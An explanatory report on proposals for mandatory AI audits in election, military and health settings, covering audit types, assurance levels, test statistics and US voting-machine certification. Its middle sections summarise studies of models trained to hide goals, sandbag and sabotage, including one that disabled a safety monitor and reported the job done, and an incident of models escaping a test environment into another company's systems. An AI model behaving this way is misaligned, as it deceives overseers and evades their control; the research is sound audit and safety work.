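# Mandatory AI risk audits for election systems, military infrastructure and health records: what they would require

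## What an AI audit is, and why these three settings are singled out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI model, a product that contains one, or the company behind it against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported finding. Most AI audits so far have been voluntary. A growing number of proposals would require independent audits before AI is used where a mistake can deprive someone of their vote, their life or the privacy of their medical records. Elections, the armed forces and health records are the leading examples. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, describes calls for independent assessment from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates.

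An early official US statement of the idea came in March 2024 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA had asked the public about AI accountability a year before and received more than 1,400 comments. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) recommended that federal agencies require, "as needed", independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI. NTIA's press release the same day (NTIA, 2024) omitted "as needed". For systems that posed a high risk to rights or safety, the report recommended mandatory evaluation or certification "in some circumstances", sometimes both before release and on a continuing basis.

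Alan Davidson, who then headed the agency, gave reporters a narrower version. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, he wanted compulsory audits for the highest-risk systems, such as those that directly affect physical safety or health, and compared them to the financial audits of public companies. He also said that high risk will look different from sector to sector (Axios, 2024). So a general duty to audit high-risk AI doesn't specify which uses it covers, and somebody has to decide that for each sector.

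The agency also doubted that enough auditors existed. In *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, the full text of the same document, Goodman (2024) conceded that audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible because AI auditing was still immature, and that a requirement might need a delayed start. Goodman expected a requirement to speed the field's growth. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, disagreed, arguing in a statement carried by ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that voluntary frameworks adapt faster and that American firms should be hiring AI engineers rather than auditors and lawyers. Part of this dispute is empirical, since a legal requirement will certainly produce more auditors, but it is less clear that they will be good at the job.

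### Model, system, audit, certificate

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that predicts which patients on its wards will become dangerously ill within a day. The *model* is the trained program that turns a patient's readings into a risk score. The *system* is the model and everything used with it, including the software that feeds it data from the hospital's records, the score at which an alarm sounds, and the nurses who answer the alarm. A good model can be part of a bad system. If the hospital sets the alarm score too low, nurses face so many false alarms that they stop looking. If laboratory results reach the software six hours late, the score reflects the patient's condition hours earlier.

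An *evaluation* is a test that measures what the model does. For example, the vendor might run it on 10,000 old patient records and count how many of the patients who later deteriorated were flagged. An *audit* compares the result with a standard, perhaps along with other evidence such as alarm logs and staff interviews, and reports whether the tool meets the standard. *Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that the product meets the standard, though many audits end with a report but no certificate.

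Usage is looser than this. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. Goodman treats audits as one kind of evaluation and uses the word only for independent ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add *verification*, which means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. A legislator who writes "evaluation" but means "audit" may get a number with no standard to judge it by.

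Who conducts an audit matters as much as what the audit is called. In a first-party audit, the vendor examines its own tool. In a second-party audit, the examiner has a stake in the deal, either as the hospital buying the tool or as a consultant under contract to one side. A third-party auditor is independent of both the vendor and the hospital.

Even then, independence comes in degrees. Bogen measures it by who decides which systems the auditor sees, which questions the auditor may ask, and whether the answers are published. An outside firm that lets the vendor decide all three is hardly independent. Another problem is that the company under audit often pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that a company cannot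 shop around for a lenient auditor. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told NTIA that without sound incentives, independence and access, nobody can be sure an audit is more than "audit-washing", a term Goodman and Julia Trehu had coined the year before for the use of weak audits.

### Three activities under one name

Much of the confusion about AI audits comes from using one word for three quite different jobs.

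A *behaviour test* examines the model by itself. The auditor feeds it inputs and records the outputs, such as risk scores for old patients, answers to dangerous questions, or code with or without flaws. These tests are comparatively inexpensive to repeat, but they can prove only a limited amount. CDT's overview calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers want them to.

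A *check in place* examines the whole system where people use it. For the hospital, this means testing whether the tool works on the hospital's own patients, with its late laboratory results and tired night staff, and whether patients do better as a result.

In a *company check*, the auditor examines whether the developer follows its own rules, without needing to run the model. For example, if the developer has promised to test every update before shipping it, the auditor looks for the test records.

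Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, draws a related distinction on the forum LessWrong between generating facts and analysing evidence that a company supplies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, generates facts when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and analyses supplied evidence when it reviews the AI company Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Buck thinks the two tasks require different skills, doubts that one organisation should do both, and finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* combines them.

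Brundage and colleagues do so because they are concerned about "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, hardware and a company's decision-making, and that a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. The two positions can be reconciled if different specialists do the testing and reviewing and someone is responsible for putting the results together.

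The hospital would need more than one of the three. Brundage and colleagues direct their proposal at the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, reasoning that making those models safer improves every product built on them. They argue that an audit of a firm that builds on one of these models is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. But they also accept that high-risk uses need their own checks where they are deployed. Even if a developer's paperwork is exemplary, its tool can still fail on a particular ward.

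### Five questions to ask of any audit rule

The phrase "independent audit" in a law therefore settles very little. A rule's requirements depend on the answers to five questions: what the auditor examines, what standard applies, who the auditor is, what access the auditor has, and what happens if the system fails. For the hospital's tool, the answers might be as follows.

| Question | Behaviour test | Check in place | Company check |
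|---|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor examine? | The model's scores on old patient records | The tool on the wards, with its alarms and the staff who answer them | The vendor's testing, security and release decisions |
| Against what standard? | A limit on missed cases | The hospital's targets for patient outcomes | The vendor's written safety policy |
| Who is the auditor? | A testing laboratory | Clinicians from another hospital | An audit firm |
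| With what access? | The model, and records the vendor has never seen | Alarm logs, patient outcomes, staff interviews | Internal documents and employees |
| What follows from failure? | The hospital does not buy | The hospital resets the alarm or switches the tool off | The vendor corrects its practice or loses a certificate |

An audit needs to record which system was examined and when, because developers constantly change models, surrounding software and settings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it rests on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A rule that requires only one audit, before deployment, covers only the version that the auditor examined.

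There are two kinds of standard, and laws often leave unclear which kind they require. A *process standard* requires an organisation to do something, such as keep a risk register (a written list of what might go wrong and who is responsible for each item). An auditor can inspect the register in an afternoon without running the AI tool, so a tool that misses a third of all cases passes if the register lists that problem. A *performance threshold* sets a result that the tool must reach, such as missing fewer than 5% of cases. If the test records include 400 patients who deteriorated, a tool that missed 19 of them would pass and one that missed 20 would fail.

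Thresholds have weaknesses too, despite this apparent advantage. A tool that flags every patient on the ward would meet the 5% limit on missed cases but be useless, so the standard also needs a limit on false alarms. And a threshold covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure, whereas a duty to look for new risks may reveal others. Bogen accepts that precise tests are good at forcing action, since a regulator can bar a product that fails one, but warns against sacrificing broader inquiry for precision. Bogen also says evaluators should set the acceptable range before they run the test, because otherwise whatever score the tool gets can become the pass mark.

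Process standards may be common because they are easier to write. Poulos's *A Federal AI Authority*, a 2026 congressional campaign platform from Massachusetts, would make the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework a binding minimum. The framework covers how organisations govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but it does not set the error rate at which a hospital must stop using a tool.

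Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" based partly on how much access the auditor has. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. Higher levels reduce that reliance by giving the auditor more access, including to the inner workings of models, records of training and internal decisions, and staff. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Level 1 matches the best of current practice. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no law could sensibly demand them today.

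Buck describes a dilemma for an auditor without enough access. If the auditor fills the gaps with a best guess, any company doing worse than outsiders suppose gains by staying silent. If the auditor assumes the worst, the company can tell everyone that the auditor does not know what is going on. Something like this happened when the rating site AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind then called the ratings less credible. Compulsory access would remove the dilemma, which is one of the better arguments for requiring audits by law.

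Without consequences for failure, an audit only provides information. NTIA described accountability as a chain in which access to information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences through regulators, courts or the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the agency that assessments "are themselves not a form of accountability".

### Elections, the military and health records

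In elections, software compares the signature on a postal ballot with the one on file, and matching programs compare voter rolls with other records to find people who have died or moved. A false mismatch can deprive an eligible citizen of a vote. The Brennan Center describes more modest experiments in the 2024 US election, in which AI drafted social media posts and told voters where polling places were and when they were open.

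Armed forces use AI to identify possible targets from imagery and other data, compare plans, and forecast which supplies and spare parts a unit will need. The Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million in 2025 to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal by Verma, Salha and colleagues, student fellows at Dartmouth College. In health care, models predict which patients are at risk, draft notes from consultations and summarise long records. An error in a summary can be passed from one doctor to the next, and all of these tools need access to private files to work.

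These three settings are singled out because each has strong reasons for secrecy in addition to the high stakes found in many other fields. Ballots are secret, military systems are often classified, and medical records are confidential. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency cannot replace audits of AI companies, because much of the evidence is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. The argument is stronger here because both the company selling the AI and the institution using it have secrets to protect. An auditor therefore needs special permission to see the evidence.

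No bill or platform appears to name all three settings together. The closest is a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*. MeriTalk's list of the fields it covers includes elections, health care, employment, education and criminal justice, but not the military. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require a preliminary evaluation before anyone releases or deploys a covered system, then a full independent audit if harm is plausible. Poulos would require approval before release for the largest models and for high-risk systems in regulated fields. The remit of the new authority he proposes would include election integrity and health, but not defence. Verma and colleagues focus instead on medicine and national security, and propose audits for higher-impact systems and expert board review for those with the highest impact. Brundage and colleagues also single out health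 and defence as areas where government buyers should set especially strong audit requirements.

The demand for audits is therefore spread over separate rules, each with its own answers to the five questions. The military has its own instructions, including a June 2026 presidential memorandum that, according to ML Strategies' summary, speeds up military adoption of AI and tightens vendor accountability. Other measures apply to developers regardless of how their models are used. These include an Illinois law of July 2026 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A company that sold one model to a county election office, an army command and a hospital would have to satisfy three sets of rules for those uses, and possibly a fourth for having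 built the model.

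## What testing a model can and cannot prove

A behaviour test is the easiest kind of check to write into law because it can produce a score. The score is useful only if the testers would have noticed a fault had there been one. Researchers have measured this by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them without saying what to look for.

### Planted faults and blind auditors

The best-known exercise of this kind dates from March 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to seek high marks from the grading system used in training, whether or not its answers served the user. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

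The teams' success seems to have depended on their access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, contrast two of the teams. One had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, and found the aim. The other could only send questions through an API, a connection that returns just the model's answers, and failed. But this was one model and four teams, and the only team limited to the API could simply have been the weakest.

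Human teams are also hard to reuse, because they cannot forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead, and tested 56 models rather than one. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. All had further training not to disclose it. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous rule.

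With only a chat window, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's inner workings. White-box tools, which do examine those workings, all did worse, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator often had good evidence and misread it. For example, one model grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator had summaries describing exactly that but concluded that the model was a flatterer.

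This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, but the winning team there had the training data as well as the weights, and the AI investigator did not. The data may have been more useful than the weights. The investigator was also Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable models to make better use of their tools. A harder problem to solve is that the success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest, and an auditor of a commercial model does not know which type it resembles.

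Anthropic tested its own release procedure in a similar way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and one researcher, given two hours, correctly classified all five models. The automated auditor on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly marked the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but its averages did not separate them from the harmless versions, which also misbehaved occasionally. The saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so the exercise sets a minimum that any release audit ought to meet.

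Auditors did far worse when the fault was deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters for any rule that restricts models with dangerous abilities, since a model that conceals an ability will pass. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It had missed one of the two that sandbagged and wrongly flagged all three that did not. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

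Permission to train did help in another way, because training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes raised the scores of other models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of auditors cannot yield reliable error rates, and that the auditors' opponents had built the models specifically to fool them. A regulator should still take the false positives seriously, because a rule that barred models on the team's first verdict would have barred three that were not sandbagging and allowed one that was.

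### When it helps to look inside

Whether an auditor needs access to a model's internals depends on what the auditor wants to know. Across three tasks, Goyal and colleagues separately varied three resources: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a program the auditor could use to analyse the results. The first two tasks used small purpose-built models, and the third used four large language models. Scores for the second and third tasks give the probability that the auditor's program rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

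| The auditor's question | What helped most | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model favour one group over another? | More queries and a larger analysis program | More queries cut the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the program was large enough; inner access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Inner access | With the model's bare prediction alone, about 0.50 however many queries the auditor made |
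| Is the model's reply a lie? | A view of one inner layer | 0.92 from 100 transcripts with that layer; 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without it |

The first result helps auditors of narrow tools. To test whether signature-matching software rejects one group's ballots more often, an auditor needs many signatures but very little of the vendor's confidential code. The second shows that an auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers cannot detect a dishonest company that controls the connection and substitutes better ones. In the third, almost all the benefit came from seeing the inner layer nearest the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A developer worried about trade secrets could therefore reveal fairly little and still make this particular check much stronger.

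Adding evidence from inside a model does not automatically make an audit report better. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) covers 60 cases in which an AI auditor wrote reports with and without such evidence. The evidence changed what the reports cited, but a technical-looking citation can still fail to support its claim, and a court or an election board would struggle to notice.

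### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose an auditor runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor can then work out how high *p* could be before a clean run would be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

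Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
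| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor would need some 470,000 tests to support the claim in the last row. If an expert takes one minute to judge each answer, checking 300,000 tests takes 5,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Automated grading is faster but introduces its own errors. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the bound when no failures are observed doubles to 6/*n*.

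The tests must also be independent, and those in large test sets often are not. Treutlein and colleagues' 2,100 transcripts came from about 700 starting instructions. If transcripts from the same instruction tend to pass or fail together, the effective number of tests is closer to 700, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures would be 0.43% instead of 0.14%. The problem is much worse when a test set is one question reworded a thousand times.

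The most serious limitation is that the bound covers only the kind of case that the auditor sampled. Let *q* be the share of real use that the tests did not represent at all. The model could fail every time in that share, so the tests can guarantee only that the overall failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* + *q*. If 1% of a hospital's patients are of a kind missing from the test records, no number of additional tests on those records can guarantee a failure rate below 1%. A ward tool that passed 3,000 tests without a failure would seem to fail less than once in 1,000 uses. But if a tenth of its patients are unlike those in the records and it fails on 5% of them, it fails at least once in 200 uses.

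With full access and all the available data, Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other types. For two models and one type of lie, they did no better than chance. Extra training data generally made performance on other types slightly worse, probably because the detectors became more closely fitted to the original type. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. METR (2026) thought this might have weakened Anthropic's own assessment of one of its models.

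Auditors can respond by searching for specific failures instead of sampling at random, as they mostly did in the blind exercises. A targeted search is far more likely to find rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary uses, 100 random tests will miss the problem more than a third of the time, whereas an investigator who suspects the right thing may find it in ten. But the rule of three doesn't apply to a targeted search, because the cases are not a sample of real use. An auditor who wants both a failure rate and a decent chance of finding the worst faults therefore has to do random and targeted testing separately, and a law that demands "testing" does not specify which kind.

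### Benchmarks as legal standards

A legislator who wants a pass mark will probably choose a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, because it is inexpensive, repeatable and easy to name in a statute. Brundage and colleagues list poor quality, contamination and doubtful validity among the problems with assessments that rely on benchmarks.

A test is valid if its score measures what the law is meant to regulate. A model that answers medical examination questions well may still leave an allergy out of a patient's summary, because the examination doesn't test summarising. Even a test of the right behaviour can be scored badly. In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, two of the three saboteur models had average misbehaviour scores no worse than those of the harmless models. A legal limit on the average would not have distinguished those two from the harmless models. A rule that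 required someone to read the worst transcripts would have caught both, although it is harder to state as a number.

Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies, end up in a model's training data, so that the model can score well from memory. A legal standard makes this more likely, because the law normally has to specify what companies must pass, and companies have a strong incentive to practise for it. Brundage and colleagues propose running tests in secure environments where the company cannot watch, partly to prevent "teaching to the test". A regulator could also publish the syllabus and some sample questions but keep the actual test secret, as examination boards do, although outsiders would then find it harder to check the test's quality.

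Benchmarks also stop being useful once every new model scores near the top, because they no longer separate good models from bad ones. This is called saturation. On a 500-question test, the difference between 98% and 99% is five questions, and ten mistakes in the answer key would be enough to make that difference meaningless. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Legislatures take years to revise a statute, so a benchmark named in an Act could easily be useless before the Act takes effect.

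A score applies only to a model in the setup in which it was tested. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same model as the investigator throughout, but its success rate ranged from 22.3% to 58.0% depending on the tool they gave it. Taylor and colleagues found that one worked example could raise a model's score, sometimes even when the model had not been deliberately underperforming. The number of attempts also matters, because a model is more likely to succeed at least once in ten tries than in one. If the law leaves these choices to developers, they can pick the setup that gives the highest score for a useful skill, and one too weak to reveal a dangerous ability when they want a low score.

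A statute could still set numerical thresholds. It should probably name the harm, the tolerable rate and the body responsible for measuring it, and let that body choose the test questions. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that auditors should define the measures themselves instead of checking the ones a company has selected.

### Why an audit goes stale

After the model is updated, the 300,000 clean results are evidence about the previous version. They are still somewhat informative, since the new version probably resembles the old one, but the bound no longer holds. If an expert spent one minute checking each test, repeating the work every month would take about 30 people working full-time.

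The system can also change while the model stays the same, which Brundage and colleagues call *configuration drift*. Their examples include changes to the standing instructions a company gives its model, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the databases it consults, its memory of earlier conversations and the tools it may use. Suppose a hospital's assistant could only answer questions about drugs when the auditor tested it, and a later update lets it enter prescriptions. The model's error rate might not have changed, but a wrong answer that a doctor would have read and rejected now goes to the pharmacy as an order.

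Customers also change models by *fine-tuning* them, which means training a finished model a little further on their own examples. Sheshadri and colleagues showed how much this can change a model. They started from Llama 3.3, which anyone can download. For half of their 56 models, they planted the behaviour using just 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary conversations to keep the model normal on other subjects. An audit of Llama 3.3 itself would not have revealed the planted behaviour. A hospital or an army command that trained a model on its own documents would not intend to plant anything, but it would still end up with a model that no auditor had examined.

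A buyer could forbid changes to the audited version. That keeps the audit valid for longer, but it leaves known flaws in place, and the audit can still go out of date when the patients, the ballots or the battlefield change. Brundage and colleagues prefer to match the timing of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would review slow-changing things, such as a company's governance and safety culture, once or twice a year and look again after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover fast-changing settings and raise an alarm when a system departs from what the auditors approved. The reviews triggered by events are the hard part to write into law, because someone has to define which updates are big enough to require a new audit, and a developer that ships changes every week will want a narrow definition.

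### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in what the auditor can see and equally in what the auditor must still take on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | Taken on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
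| 2: moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's inner workings; samples of training records; safety documents; interviews across departments | That the sampled parts are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Full view of every model; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
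| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for laws now under discussion. A level 1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but cannot tell whether staff do what the paperwork says. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations, which exposes cherry-picked results, and confirms that the model on sale is the one the auditor examined. Without that confirmation, a certificate might refer to a model no customer uses.

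The blind exercises suggest roughly what each level would catch. The team that failed in March 2025 had about the same access as a level 1 auditor, perhaps slightly less. Level 2 auditors would see the single inner layer that greatly improved lie detection. They would also see some of the training data, which may have decided the outcome of the 2025 exercise, but only level 3 auditors would see all of it.

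*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside tests of leading models still run through an API. Outside testers' access also varies by company. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first level 1 audits.

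In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. The work done since then has been deeper than level 1 in some ways but much shorter than level 2. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers could not question the main model involved.

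Charnock and colleagues propose making such visits permanent. Outside evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, the company would have to give reasons for refusing a request, and the evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. This would expose more of the company's secrets, because evaluators working in its offices would also see things unrelated to their evaluation. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators. Six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An agreement to hire an auditor does not settle how much access the auditor will have, and the blind exercises suggest that the auditor's findings will depend largely on that access.

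### Is partial evidence better than none?

Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call a level 1 exercise an audit, but argue that it still provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. METR's work supports this. It found vulnerabilities in March, and when it reviewed a later Anthropic risk report, it noted minor misbehaviour that the company's own assessment had missed, though it agreed with most of the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the industry's view, also accepts that outside assessment can add independence and expertise in appropriate contexts.

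People may mistake a partial audit for a complete one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva) warns that a badly built system of assessment could miss the most consequential risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". A county official who sees a certificate may skip checks they would otherwise have made, leaving voters worse off than if there had been no audit.

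A reproducible failure is informative however narrow the test. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, deleted the patterns that the monitor searched for and reported the job done. An auditor can interpret that failure without reading 300,000 more transcripts. A clean result is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and suspicion alone may be very weak evidence, as Taylor and colleagues' innocent models show. A limited audit is therefore a reasonable basis for stopping a model that has demonstrably failed, but a poor basis for declaring one safe. Brundage and colleagues' sample wording for a level 1 finding reflects this by stating the length of the evaluation and the type of access, and that within those limits the auditor "found no evidence" of one particular ability.

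## Election systems: voting-machine certification and the AI it does not cover

American voting machines already go through much of what AI audit proposals would require. Before voters use a new machine, an accredited outside laboratory usually tests one fixed version of it against a published federal standard. The software that helps decide who stays on the voter roll or whether a postal ballot is counted rarely goes through a comparable check, and some of it now uses AI.

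### From application to certificate

Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in the Help America Vote Act of 2002, after the disputed presidential election of 2000. The commission writes standards for voting machines, accredits laboratories to test them and certifies the machines that pass. Its *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025) lists a few requirements that the Act sets for every machine used in a federal election. Voters must be able to check and change their choices, voters with disabilities must have the same access as everyone else, and officials must have a paper record they can recount by hand.

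The Act also limits errors to the rate in the 2002 federal standards, which allow at most one mistake in 500,000 ballot positions (the ovals or boxes a voter might mark) during testing. Most AI proposals lack a numerical threshold like this. To show that a machine meets the limit, a laboratory would need, by the rule of three, to test about 1.5 million positions without an error, or 30,000 ballots with 50 positions each. A scanner can process that many, and the laboratory can check the results without expert judgment because it knows which ovals it filled in.

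The detailed standard is the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) 2.0, which the commission adopted in February 2021. It breaks 15 broad principles down into more than 1,000 requirements. The guidelines are voluntary in that each state chooses whether to require compliance, but a manufacturer must comply to sell in a state that does, as Princeton CITP's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified* explains. By the Election Assistance Commission's count, 41 states require some part of the federal programme, but only about a dozen jurisdictions require a full federal certificate. The others accept testing by an accredited laboratory or testing against federal standards.

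The Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026) sets out the steps for certification. The manufacturer applies, then draws up a test plan with a laboratory for the commission to approve. The laboratory tests accuracy, security, accessibility and durability. The manufacturer or the laboratory can ask the commission for a definitive interpretation of any ambiguous requirement. The manufacturer fixes whatever fails, and the laboratory then reports that the machine meets every requirement. If the commission accepts the report, the manufacturer hands over a *trusted build*, a copy of the software compiled under controlled conditions, with its *hash*, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. A county can compare the hash of the software on its own machines with the certified hash.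 For voting machines, this answers a question that Brundage and colleagues raised about AI models, which is how to confirm that the product in use is the one the auditor examined.

Certification is slow and fairly expensive. One laboratory told the commission that a new machine may need 6,000 to 8,000 individual tests, and manufacturers typically pay about $1 million for them. The first application under the 2021 guidelines arrived in February 2023, and the first certificate, for Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0, followed in July 2025. The open-source manufacturer VotingWorks waited nearly two years for its certificate, according to *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026).

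State approval comes next and can take weeks or months more. Texas charges $3,000 for each component, sends a panel of examiners to inspect the machine and holds public hearings. North Carolina requires the vendor to post a bond or letter of credit that would cover the cost of a new election if a defect made one necessary. No AI audit proposal described so far would make the vendor bear as much of the cost of failure.

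The Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* lists four systems certified to the current guidelines as of October 2026, one of them a revision of another. Most counties therefore still use machines built to older standards, and they may keep using and even buying them if state law allows. Replacing all of the country's voting equipment in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion.

### An auditor's supervisor with no commissioners

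President Trump removed the federal election agency's last three commissioners on 9 July 2026. *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency* (Huseman, 2026) reported that this left the agency unable to act, but its staff have continued to certify machines under powers the commissioners had delegated to them. VotingWorks got its certificate in September.

The Election Assistance Commission (2026) acknowledged in August, however, that without commissioners it cannot adopt new guidelines, accredit laboratories or withdraw their accreditation. The power to withdraw accreditation matters because manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories. A draft of VVSG 2.1 was out for comment in May, but there are now no commissioners to adopt it. Barbara Simons, who has served on the commission's board of advisors since 2008, told Stella that "we're frozen in time until we have commissioners".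 The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) describes two earlier periods without a quorum, one more than four years long, and notes that such gaps delayed new guidelines and laboratory accreditation.

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) can decertify a machine that turns out to breach the standard. Its archived 2009 page, *How Does a Voting System Get Certified by the EAC?*, calls this "the ultimate sanction". The manufacturer can no longer describe the machine as certified, and the commission tells election officials and the public. But the commission has no general power to order a county to stop using the machine, so whether the county must stop depends on state law.

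### The tools outside the certificate

The guidelines define a voting system by twelve functions, from setting up ballots to producing records for audits. None of them involves deciding who may vote, so a machine can meet every requirement even if thousands of eligible people are missing from the roll.

| Tool | Does it use AI today? | What rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Voter-registration database | Mostly ordinary database software | Federal law requires a statewide list; the EAC's guidelines for the software are voluntary and at an early stage |
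| Roll matching, which compares the roll with other records | Mostly fixed rules; some offices use AI tools | Federal limits on removing voters; no required accuracy test |
| Signature checking for postal ballots | Yes, in many jurisdictions | State law; no federal certification |
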